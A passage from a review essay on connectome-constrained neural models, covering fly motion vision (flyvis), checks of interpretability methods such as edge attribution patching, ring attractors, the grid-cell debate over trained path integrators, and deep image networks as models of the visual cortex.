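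The researchers switched on a group of sensory neurons in the model and recorded which other neurons fired. Switching on the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real weights but in only one of 100 with shuffled weights.

Shiu and colleagues also simulated activating each of 106 cell types, then used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and ten of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would not have this effect also did. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, while guessing that none would have the effect would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 predictions they tested, the model agreed with experiment 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen.

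The more persuasive results are the ones that are not obvious from the wiring. One group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 synapses onto a cell that triggers grooming of the antennae, yet the model predicted that these neurons would barely activate it, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, this happens because the touch-sensitive neurons also excite three cells that inhibit the grooming cell.

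The model has no background activity, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself affects no other cell. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and treats every neuron as a spiking cell with the same properties. These simplifications matter less for tracing a route from taste to feeding than they would for motion detection, which relies on timing differences between cells that often do not spike.

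Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*, also used no task training. They predicted each neuron's responses by adding up the paths through the whole-brain connectome that lead to that neuron from the cells just behind the photoreceptors. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with 22 recorded responses to light and dark, compared with 0.33 for an earlier connectome-based model. This fits the finding that flyvis could predict ON and OFF preferences even with random parameters.

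### What the wiring leaves open

The same wiring can produce different activity, depending on how strong the synapses are. Suppose a connectome shows that a neuron excites itself through ten synapses, but does not show their strength. If the neuron's activity is multiplied at each step by ten times the strength of one synapse, then at a strength of 0.08 the activity shrinks by 20% per step and dies away, while at 0.12 it grows by 20% per step.

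Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that classify handwritten digits to test when wiring best predicts the activity of individual units. They treated one network as the brain, then trained a second on the same task, giving it the first one's wiring but not its connection strengths. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching units had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38, since there were more unknown strengths and more ways to do the task. Adding a noisy estimate of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Flyvis has both advantages, because the fly's wiring is sparse and synapse counts give some information about strength.

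Recording a few neurons can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave a "student" network the wiring of a "teacher" but not the properties of its individual neurons, then trained it to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. The student predicted the activity of the teacher's other neurons well above chance, whereas a student without the wiring did not. Two of the teachers used fly connectomes, one from a larva's movement circuit and one from the adult circuit that tracks the fly's heading.

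The number of neurons they had to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. For example, if the activity of a thousand neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, its dimensionality is three, and a few well-chosen recordings may reveal how much of each pattern is present. The theory also estimates which neurons are most useful to record.

In the fly, the subtype T4c prefers upward motion. Some of the 50 flyvis models reproduced this preference, others had a T4c that preferred downward motion, and in a third group T4c had no preference. In the models with a downward preference, two of T4c's input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their ON and OFF preferences. Recording T4c alone is therefore enough to rule out the models that are wrong about Mi4 and Mi9.

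Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that task error could help to choose between models when no recordings are available. The upward models, which have the correct direction preference, had the lowest average error, 5.297, but this was only 0.4% below the downward models' 5.316. Models with no preference averaged 5.357. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained such models under nominally identical conditions and found this method unreliable. The models did the task about equally well each time, but the group with the lowest error did not consistently match the fly's neurons. Wiring and a task can produce good candidate models, but choosing the right one may still require recordings.

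Another approach is to include recordings in the training. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, using a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. They trained it on brief responses to drifting stripes, and its activity generalised to new contrasts and natural scenes.

### Does the fly's exact wiring help?

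Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested whether a network with the fly's wiring learns faster than one with scrambled connections, as it might if evolution has tuned that wiring for vision. When both networks started from the same untrained parameters, their errors on a motion task were almost the same. An earlier comparison had favoured the fly's wiring, with an error of 0.514 for flyvis and 0.698 for a randomly wired version after five training steps. But both networks in that comparison had started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring. Flyvis was also less active than the randomly wired network, but not less active than a rewired network in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections.

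This shows that the original advantage was an artefact, but it doesn't show that wiring is unimportant. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, whereas the released flyvis models were trained for 250,000. The stricter control also left at least two-thirds of the fly's connections in place, because each of its 250,000 swaps changed two connections.

In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) built networks from the fly's whole-brain connectome and trained the strength of every connection. They compared these with networks whose wiring had been randomised. The networks had to distinguish blue from yellow, circles from stars, and more dots from fewer. All of them distinguished the colours easily. On the other two tasks, the results depended on which features the randomised wiring shared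 with the fly's.

| Randomised network | Total wiring length | Average connection length | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets chosen freely | Much longer | Longer | Higher |
| Targets chosen freely, then connections removed | Same | Longer | Higher |
| Synapses shuffled among pairs of neurons at similar distances | Same | Same | Lower |
| Same neurons connected, synapse counts shuffled | Same | Same | Lower |

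The evidence supports the claim that the real wiring beats networks with the same mix of short and long connections, though it includes only one example of each kind of randomisation. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude more broadly in their abstract that the real wiring is more accurate for the same total length of wiring, but the network in the second row used the same total length and did better.

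This model also gives long connections an unusual advantage, because activity spreads for only three steps and a signal crosses a connection of any length in one step. If saving wire explains part of the fly's layout, that explanation depends on distances between cells, so it does not apply to an artificial network in software, where connections have no length.

### Flyvis and ordinary image networks

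In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested how far conclusions drawn from flyvis depend on the choice of comparison, intervention and trained model. As comparisons, Dhawan trained 15 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, to estimate optic flow from the same film. The smallest had 8,161 parameters, as many as flyvis with its decoder, and the largest had nearly a million.

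On 16 film clips, the convolutional networks of all three sizes had a lower average error than flyvis. Flyvis had an error of 1,133, and the convolutional networks averaged 1,099, 1,041 and 1,029 from smallest to largest. A program that always reported no motion would have had an error of 1,210. The released files do not record which clips flyvis trained on, so it may even have trained on some of these.

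The comparison cannot isolate the effect of wiring. Flyvis has feedback loops, trained time constants and parameters shared by cell type, and its decoder and length of training differ from those of the other networks. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour.

Dhawan first compared the networks on illusions. In reverse-phi, a pattern swaps light and dark with each step it moves, and both people and flies see it moving backwards. With stripes repeating every 30 degrees, between 14 and 46 of the 50 flyvis models gave the reversed direction, depending on the speed. Convolutional networks did the same at some speeds. Many motion detectors would too, because swapping light and dark in regular stripes is equivalent to shifting them by half a period, so a 4-degree step forwards looks like an 11-degree step backwards. Showing this illusion is therefore weak evidence that a network uses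 the fly's mechanism.

Most flyvis models failed to reproduce a second illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 flyvis models would respond like the fly. Only three did for each orientation of the pattern, and none did for both. None of the convolutional networks responded like the fly. A model can thus match many recordings from a circuit and still not reproduce a behaviour that the circuit supports.

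The last comparison used adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an algorithm designs to cause a mistake. Dhawan searched for the smallest change in brightness that would reverse the direction of motion in a network's output. At medium contrasts, flyvis required a change of 0.23 to 0.27 times the contrast of the stripes, about twice as much as the smallest convolutional networks. The larger ones required 0.19 to 0.21, so most of the advantage disappeared. Flyvis was more robust at full contrast, where no perturbation within the limit reversed any of the ten flyvis models tested, but three of six convolutional networks reversed. Comparing flyvis only with the network of matching size might have led researchers to credit the fly's wiring with a robustness that larger convolutional networks nearly share.

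### Checking attribution against every connection

Flyvis is more useful for testing interpretability methods. It has only 604 classes of connection, each from one cell type to another, so Dhawan could disable each class in turn and measure the effect. If $M$ is the model's motion signal and $M_j$ is the signal without connection $j$, the effect is

$$e_j = \frac{M - M_j}{M}$$

Doing this for every connection in a large language model would take an enormous number of runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the calculus behind training to find how steeply $M$ changes as each connection strength $w_j$ changes, and assumes that this slope stays the same until the strength reaches zero:

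$$M - M_j \approx w_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j}$$

With a strength of 0.5 and a slope of 4, the estimated drop is 2. The estimate can fail near a threshold. Suppose a unit receives 3 from an excitatory connection and −5 from an inhibitory one, so its total is −2 and its output is zero. Weakening the inhibition slightly leaves the output at zero, so the slope and the estimated effect are also zero. But removing the inhibition would raise the output to 3.

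The formula applies when a connection is set to zero. Researchers often replace a connection's signal with an average instead, because the receiving neuron may behave oddly without its usual input. They then have to subtract the effect of the replacement signal from the estimate. Dhawan compared both versions of the method with the true effects in ten flyvis models, taking the averages from films of motion in other directions.

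| Estimate made for | True effect measured by | Rank correlation | How often a true top-20 connection outranks another | Share of the true top 20 in the estimated top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | Setting to zero | 0.89 | 93% | 50% |
| Setting to zero | Replacing with an average | 0.13 | 93% | 49% |
| Replacing with an average | Replacing with an average | 0.87 | 97% | 66% |

When the estimate and the intervention did not match, the method was still good at picking out important connections, but its ranking of all 604 connections had almost no relation to their true effects. Even the best version missed about seven of the true top 20. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope at 20 points instead of using one, did worse when matched to the intervention, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 on the two behaviours tested. This is probably because it weakened all the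 connections together, while the true effects came from disabling them one at a time.

Knowing each connection's individual effect was still not enough to find a working circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by true effect, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero. The typical model needed 320 of its 604 connections to reproduce its original output on at least six of eight test films.

Dhawan found much smaller circuits after replacing the missing signals with their averages from the same film. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a set of connections that passed the test, usually a set of only four or five. Only three of those sets contained any path from the eye to the decoder. The other 13 could not have been processing the film, and passed because the average signals already carried information about it.

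### Fifty models with different circuits

Forty of the 50 models gave the correct output on at most two of the eight films when T4 and T5 were silenced. Two models still passed the test. The decoder takes input directly from T4 and T5, so some of the errors may come from the missing input rather than from the loss of a step in the circuit.

To avoid this problem, Dhawan examined the tuning of the T4 and T5 cells themselves. The cell types that anatomy places in the motion pathway were enough to preserve most of that tuning in only four of the 50 models. Dhawan also searched for a sufficient group by adding cell types one at a time to a basic set, which succeeded in 25 models and failed in the other 25. Every sufficient group found this way included Mi1, but the other members varied. The models in which the search failed were not detectably worse at the task.

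A model can keep its original tuning even if that tuning differs from the fly's. Even in the intact models, only 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with 100 expected by chance. The test also ignored the size of the responses. When Dhawan required the responses in six of the successful models to stay between half and twice their original size, only two of the groups still passed.

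The size of the circuit depended on how Dhawan described it. In those six models, the search had added four to nine cell types, which brought in 71 to 164 classes of connection. Dhawan could remove all but 13 to 31 of these classes and the models still passed the original test. This is another case of degeneracy, as in the crustacean stomach circuit.

### What a claim about a mechanism has to name

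The explanation of T4 is about fly cells, but an artificial network could take the same steps by delaying one signal and comparing it with a neighbouring one. Dhawan's convolutional networks received 15 frames at a time, so they had the information to do this, but we would have to look inside them to find out whether they do.

The lessons about method carry over more directly, because they concern interventions on trained networks rather than facts about flies. A claim that certain parts of a network detect motion should state whether those parts are cell types or connections, what replaced the signals from the other parts, and which trained model the researcher tested. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the result from a language model also depended on the intervention. Developers rarely train a large language model 50 times, so a circuit found in one copy may be specific to that copy.

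The claim should also specify the task and the permitted error. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (*ApproxBrain*, 2026) studied a simulated fly walking circuit of 148 neurons that other researchers had extracted from a larger model. Removing any one of its three interneurons, the cells between the inputs and the motor neurons, stopped it from working. Doubling the permitted loss in performance allowed other circuits of about the same size to pass too. Changing only the task led to two circuits of 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons that every circuit had to keep, the two used 11 neurons between them and shared only three.

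## Heading cells and grid cells in brains and trained networks

The model of the fly's motion vision started from a measured wiring diagram. By contrast, theorists in the 1990s proposed a network of simple rate units that could keep track of the direction an animal faces, and researchers only later found its main parts in another circuit in the fly's brain. Similar models of cells that track position led to a long argument over what trained networks can reveal about the brain.

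Both kinds of tracking rely on path integration, in which an animal adds up its movements to work out where it is or which way it faces. Someone who walks ten steps north and ten steps east in the dark knows that her starting point lies to the southwest.

### A ring that remembers a direction

Suppose $N$ neurons form a ring, and neuron $i$ prefers the heading $\theta_i$. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, and neurons with opposite preferences inhibit each other. The firing rate $r_i$ follows

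$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + f\Big(I + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \big[J_1\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) - J_0\big]\, r_j\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ sets how slowly the rates change, $J_1$ is the strength of the cosine-shaped connections, and $J_0$ is a uniform inhibition. As before, $f$ sets negative totals to zero. Every neuron receives the same steady input $I$, which contains no information about heading, so the network has to hold that information in its own activity.

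It can do so because a weighted sum of cosines is another cosine. If the active neurons form a bump with its centre at heading $\psi$, the cosine part of neuron $i$'s input works out as

$$J_1 R\cos(\theta_i - \psi), \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j\cos(\theta_j - \psi)$$

This input is largest at $\psi$, where the bump already is, so it can replace the activity that decays.

An example network has eight neurons spaced 45 degrees apart, with $J_1 = 4$, $J_0 = 2$ and $I = 0.6$. The neuron at 0 degrees fires at a rate of 1, its two neighbours fire at 0.71, and the others are silent. The average rate is 0.3, so the uniform inhibition is 0.6 and cancels the steady input. $R$ is 0.25, so each neuron's remaining input is $4 \times 0.25 \times \cos\theta_i$. That is 1 for the first neuron, 0.71 for its neighbours, and zero or less for the rest. These inputs produce the same firing rates the neurons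 already have, so the bump stays.

The same bump could sit on any of the eight neurons, and in a large ring it can sit almost anywhere. An attractor is a set of states to which a network returns after a small disturbance, and this network is called a ring attractor because its stable states form a ring. If noise makes the bump taller, it shrinks back, but if noise pushes it sideways, it stays in the new place, so the remembered heading slowly drifts.

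To update the heading, the model needs two more rings that copy the bump. One sends its output back shifted by an angle $\delta$ in one direction, and the other sends it back shifted by $\delta$ in the opposite direction. A signal $v$ for turning speed makes one copy stronger and the other weaker. If the cosine-shaped excitation passes through these two rings, it becomes

$$J_1 R\Big[\tfrac{1+v}{2}\cos(\theta_i - \psi - \delta) + \tfrac{1-v}{2}\cos(\theta_i - \psi + \delta)\Big] = J_1 R\big[\cos\delta\cos(\theta_i - \psi) + v\sin\delta\sin(\theta_i - \psi)\big]$$

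When the animal is not turning, $v$ is zero and the two shifts cancel, although $J_1$ must be larger to make up for the factor $\cos\delta$. When $v$ is positive, the sine term adds input on one side of the bump and removes it on the other, so the bump moves. Its speed is about $v\tan\delta/\tau$ for small $v$. If $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds, $\delta$ is 45 degrees and $v$ is 0.1, the bump moves 1 radian, or 57 degrees, per second. Doubling $v$ doubles the speed, so the distance the bump travels is proportional to the angle the animal has turned.

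### The fly's compass

The fruit fly has "compass" neurons, also called EPG neurons, in a brain region called the central complex. Each neuron has its dendrites in one wedge of a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body (*A dynamical system approach to modeling neural network activity in Drosophila orientation*, 2026). A single bump of activity moves around this ring as the fly turns and also lines up with visual landmarks.

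In the fly, two populations of "shift" neurons connect to the compass neurons. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) concludes from the combined wiring and activity data that the fly uses the design theorists had proposed, in which two copies of the heading project back with an offset. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call the fly the most beautiful experimental confirmation of these models in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

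The units in the ring model represent head direction cells, which fire when a mammal faces a particular way. When the model was proposed, nobody had confirmed that these cells had the connections it required, so a strict mechanist could have called it a sketch. Researchers later found those connections in the fly, which completed the mapping that Kaplan's 3M requirement calls for. The model had correctly predicted an arrangement of cells and connections without including ion channels, dendrites or spikes.

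The fly's circuit also looks efficient. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) analysed a ring attractor of 25 model neurons and calculated that updating the heading was the computation it could perform most efficiently. The best inputs for this resembled those from the fly's two shift populations, which balance each other when the fly is not turning.

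The fly's circuit has the proposed architecture, but the evidence is weaker on how the bump behaves over long periods. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) shows that almost any change to the connections of a ring attractor destroys its perfectly continuous set of stable states. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) argues that no biological network can implement such an attractor exactly, so the fly's circuit could only approximate one. It proposes storing the heading in the relative timing of two pairs of oscillators instead, which produces the same bump over short periods. According to the 2021 review, nobody had yet characterised the full dynamics of the fly's circuit, which may also help to track position.

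### Grid cells and position

Mammals have cells that track position as well as cells that track heading. In the hippocampus, a place cell fires when the animal is in one or a few particular places. Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. They come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same pattern, but each cell's pattern is shifted. An animal has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing between firing places.

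Dorrell and Whittington explain why this arrangement would suit path integration. If each place had its own cell, updating would be easy, because the current cell and the latest step determine which cell should fire next. But the animal would need as many cells as places. If each cell fired at several random places, combinations of these cells could represent many more positions, but the network would have to learn separately how each combination changes with each step.

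Grid modules avoid both problems. For example, a module of three cells that repeats every three positions and a module of five cells that repeats every five can together represent a corridor with 15 positions. These eight cells are enough because each position activates a different pair. At position 7, the active cells are cell 1 in the first module and cell 2 in the second (counting from zero). A step forward advances each module by one cell, to 2 and 3, which is the code for position 8. The same rule works at every position in the corridor.

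The attractor model extends to two dimensions if the neurons form a sheet with its opposite edges joined. As the animal walks, the bump moves across the sheet, leaves at one edge and returns at the other, so each cell fires at regularly spaced locations. To shift the bump, the model also needs cells that respond to both position and direction of movement. Such cells exist in the entorhinal cortex, and Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing match the model's shifted pattern.

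Behavioural evidence also links grid cells to path integration. Removing NMDA receptors from the region in mice disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and made the mice worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington first called such evidence "specific and strong". Reviewers at the journal eLife objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the case. They still consider path integration the best explanation of grid cells.

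### Networks that learned grid-like patterns

The attractor models show how grid cells could work but not why a brain would use them, because the models' designers chose the connections to produce the grid pattern. To investigate why, experimenters train a recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another, to compute a simulated animal's position from its velocity as it wanders around a square box. Nobody specifies what the units between input and output should do, so if they develop grid patterns, the task may be the reason.

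Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported that units in trained recurrent networks developed grid-like patterns. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported a similar result the same year from a larger network. In The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*, Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, calls it "striking" that the model ended up with the biological pattern.

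In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's grids were mostly square, not hexagonal. The units in Banino's network scored no higher on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. That network also failed outside the box it was trained in. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed, the units' activity usually stayed at the values it had reached at the wall.

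Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagonal grids by changing how they trained a simple recurrent network. They kept its units' activity from going negative, because real firing rates cannot be negative. The network had to report position through simulated place cells, each with a central peak and a surrounding zone of inhibition. They also penalised large weights, which helped the network keep tracking position beyond the walls.

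Sorscher and colleagues' theory treats each unit's pattern as a sum of waves across the floor. Place cells with an inhibitory surround favour waves of one spacing. Two such waves at right angles make a square grid, and three at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal one. If each wave ranges from −1 to 1, the square sum ranges from −2 to 2, while the hexagonal sum ranges from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs a smaller constant added to remove its negative values. This gives an intuition for why requiring activity to be non-negative favours hexagons, though their own argument is about how the constraint makes groups of three waves interact.

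### The objection about the training target

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the grids came from the place-cell target, not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training methods and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even under a lenient test that counted a network as a possible success if a single unit scored above a threshold.

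| What the network had to report | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (Cartesian) or polar coordinates | No |
| Place cells with a simple central peak | No |
| Place cells with an inhibitory surround, made by subtracting a broad peak from a narrow one | Rarely |
| A particular version of these, the "difference of softmaxes" | Yes, with suitable settings |

Real place cells do not have such a surround, and giving one to the simulated cells did not improve path integration. The width of the simulated place fields also determined the spacing of the grids, so the networks could not predict the spacing in an animal. Almost every network that developed grids had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these models without already knowing that grid cells exist.

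Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicted these results. Grids appeared only with targets that favour one spacing. They had also stated, in the short summary of their *Neuron* article, that non-negative activity and the surround were both essential.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it concedes much of the objection. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a theory about the target is not a theory of path integration. Networks trained on this target developed grids even when they received no velocity input and so could not path-integrate. Recurrent networks also developed grids unreliably, even with settings for which the theory predicted them. In one search of 1,086 runs, only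 one run did better than the difference-of-softmaxes networks, and two runs with its settings but different random seeds did poorly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined new code from Sorscher's group that produced square grids from simple place cells. The code used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. Switching off fewer units removed the grids without harming path integration. Sorscher's group had reported that trained networks fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models, but Schaeffer's group warned that networks with more varied activity can fit almost any recording better.

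The theory also assumes that place cells as a population represent every part of the box in the same way. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on place-cell recordings from 320 sessions. It concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

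### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington accept that the surround is a poor model of real place cells, but they think path integration explains why the grids in a real module share an orientation. Some models that only have to represent position accurately and efficiently produce hexagonal grids, but these grids fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration to the task makes the grids line up, because the rule for moving from one cell to the next requires it.

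The best code also depends on how training rewards the separation of different positions. A "linear" objective keeps rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, whereas a "nonlinear" one stops doing so, and training then mainly separates positions that are still hard to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington compare the best codes when there are fewer neurons than positions.

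| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ordinary place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells that each fire at many places | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. One is their own, which derives grids mathematically from path integration and a few constraints. The other is from Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics, who themselves produced grid cells by training a network, but with a different objective and several added constraints.

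The original claim, that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells, is therefore wrong. There is better support for the more limited claim that grid cells are a good solution for a network that must path-integrate and represent position accurately with limited, non-negative activity. Researchers have not settled exactly which constraints are necessary. Dorrell and Whittington are not much troubled by the sensitivity to settings, because they take it to mean that a theory is correct only within a certain range. One of the eLife reviewers argued convincingly against this view that if researchers adjust the settings until grids appear, the grids are weak evidence that the task produces them.

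Trained networks also may not navigate the way animals do. In ordinary recurrent networks, units that fire in parallel bands across the floor seem to do the path integration, and the network can still track position without its grid units, whereas in the attractor model the grid cells do the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and these networks use "fundamentally different" mechanisms. No trained network has yet reproduced all the main features of grid cells, including the cells that combine position with direction.

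A familiar firing pattern is therefore poor evidence of what a unit does. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* makes the same point with deep networks that processed images of a virtual room. Some of their units resembled place cells, border cells and head direction cells. The researchers removed these units and could still work out the animal's position and heading from the remaining units.

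### Details that constrain and details that serve

If trained networks sometimes resemble the brain without its ion channels, it would help to know which biological details matter for the algorithm. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) separates details that constrain which algorithm a brain can use from those that support whatever algorithm it uses. In a computer, limited memory is a constraint because some programs will not fit, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is a supporting detail because the machine needs it to run any program. Whittington and Dorrell think that surprisingly few biological details constrain the algorithm, and that two of the most important constraints are that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy.

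A case with two neurons shows how these two details can determine what a single neuron responds to. Suppose the neurons have to represent two independent variables, $x$ and $y$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One option is to give each neuron its own variable. Rates cannot be negative, so each neuron needs a constant of 1 added, and the rates are $x + 1$ and $y + 1$. If energy cost is the mean squared activity, the total is

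$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1^2\right) = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

where 1/3 is the variance of each variable. The other option is to mix the variables by rotating the code 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. This preserves all the information, and the variances are still 1/3. But each mixture can fall as low as $-\sqrt2$, so each neuron needs a constant of $\sqrt2$:

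$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + (\sqrt2)^2\right) = \tfrac{14}{3}$$

The mixed code uses 75% more energy. If activity could be negative, neither code would need a constant and the energy use would be 2/3 for both, so there would be no reason to prefer one based on energy alone.

The result also depends on the task. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are never extreme together, so that their values fill a diamond with corners at 1 and −1 on each axis, instead of a square. Each variance is then 1/6. Separate neurons still need a constant of 1, and their mean squared activities add up to 7/3. The mixtures only fall to $-1/\sqrt2$, so they need a smaller constant and their total is 4/3, which makes the mixed code more efficient. Whittington and Dorrell use this dependence on which values occur together to explain why grid patterns sometimes warp towards rewards.

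In that example the constraints change only how neurons represent the variables. A second example, which Whittington and Dorrell take from Devon Jarvis and colleagues, involves a choice between algorithms. It is a version of XOR in which each input has a third coordinate that gives away the answer. The four inputs are

| Input $(x, y, z)$ | Correct output |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1, \Delta)$ | 1 |
| $(1, -1, -\Delta)$ | −1 |
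| $(-1, 1, -\Delta)$ | −1 |
| $(-1, -1, \Delta)$ | 1 |

A network with one hidden layer can ignore $x$ and $y$ and read the answer from $z$ with two hidden units. If $\Delta$ is small, however, those units need large weights to amplify it. The network can instead use four hidden units that each recognise one input. Taking the sum of the squared weights as the cost, the cheapest version of each solution costs

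$$\text{two units: } \frac{4}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{four units: } \frac{8}{\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2}}$$

At $\Delta = 0.5$ the two-unit solution has a cost of 8 and the four-unit solution 5.3. At $\Delta = 1$ the two-unit solution has the lower cost, 4 compared with 4.6. The costs are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. An observer could tell which algorithm the network was using from what its hidden units respond to.

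Jarvis and colleagues had already found the same crossover point by calculating which solution a network learns faster. Either energy use or learning speed could therefore explain the switch, and we cannot tell which from the crossover point.

Whittington and Dorrell reluctantly offer a provisional list of the details that matter little. They suspect that, in most cases known so far, ion channels, spikes, dendrites, glia, learning rules, molecular signalling inside cells, the balance of excitation and inhibition, and oscillations have little effect on the algorithm. They expect cortical layers, local circuits, neurotransmitters and neuromodulation to affect how the brain implements an algorithm but not which one it uses.

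They also give exceptions. Some neurons compute with spike timing, and some produce electrical events that carry more information than an ordinary spike. Dopamine can mark memories at synapses and so affect which ones the brain later replays. The dendrites that respond to one input but not to two may be another exception, although a few simple units can compute the same function.

Whittington and Dorrell write that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". To test it, researchers must know both what a brain region computes and which algorithm it uses, and in vision they often do not know even the task. The paper's examples come mostly from navigation and memory, where the task is clearer. In one example, Whittington and Dorrell write that networks trained to path-integrate learn the same attractor mechanism as the fly and the entorhinal cortex. This is questionable, because their own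 review of grid cells reports that ordinary trained networks use a different mechanism.

### Shared tasks, architectures and constraints

An explanation like the ring attractor carries over to an artificial network that shares the brain's task, architecture and constraints. A ring attractor needs feedback connections with the right symmetry and a signal that shifts the bump of activity. A network of rate units can have both, and researchers can check for them by inspecting its weights. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) reports that recurrent networks trained to track heading developed features of the biological system.

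Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Whittington and Dorrell describe sequence-memory tasks on which ordinary recurrent networks learn to hold each item in its own "slot", as the prefrontal cortex seems to do. Recurrent networks with an external memory instead learn to track their position in the sequence, more like the hippocampus. An explanation based on the first algorithm would be wrong for the second network, even if both networks gave the same answers.

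We also need to check whether the constraints hold in artificial networks. Engineers often penalise large weights during training, so the penalty calculation for the XOR example can apply directly. The two-neuron argument assumes that activity is non-negative and penalised. It often fails for language models, because the numbers that one layer passes to the next can typically be negative, and training does not usually penalise activity. Without those two constraints, the argument gives no reason to expect one number per variable. Some interpretability methods add similar constraints after training by describing a model's activity with features that are non-negative and mostly zero.

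## Deep image networks as models of the visual cortex

Grid cells fire in a distinctive pattern that researchers can look for directly in the units of a trained network. Most neurons in the visual cortex have no such pattern, so researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then measure how well the network's activity predicts the activity of the animal's neurons. Networks trained to recognise objects predict it well enough to have become the standard models of the brain areas that recognise objects. Researchers disagree about whether these networks also explain how those areas work.

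### Scoring a network against a brain

In monkeys, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) and pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular place and angle, while many neurons in IT respond to complex things such as faces.

To compare a network with one of these areas, researchers first train it on labelled photographs. These usually come from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. They then choose a layer of the network and predict a neuron's response to picture $x$ as a weighted sum of the activity in that layer:

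$$\hat y(x) = \sum_j a_j z_j(x) + b$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the activity of unit $j$ when the network receives picture $x$. Researchers fit the weights $a_j$ and the constant $b$ to the neuron's responses to most of the pictures, leaving the network unchanged. They then compute the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the remaining pictures. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next, so they divide the correlation by the highest value that this variation allows. The result is the score. If the maximum is 0.8, a correlation of 0.6 gives a score of 0.75.

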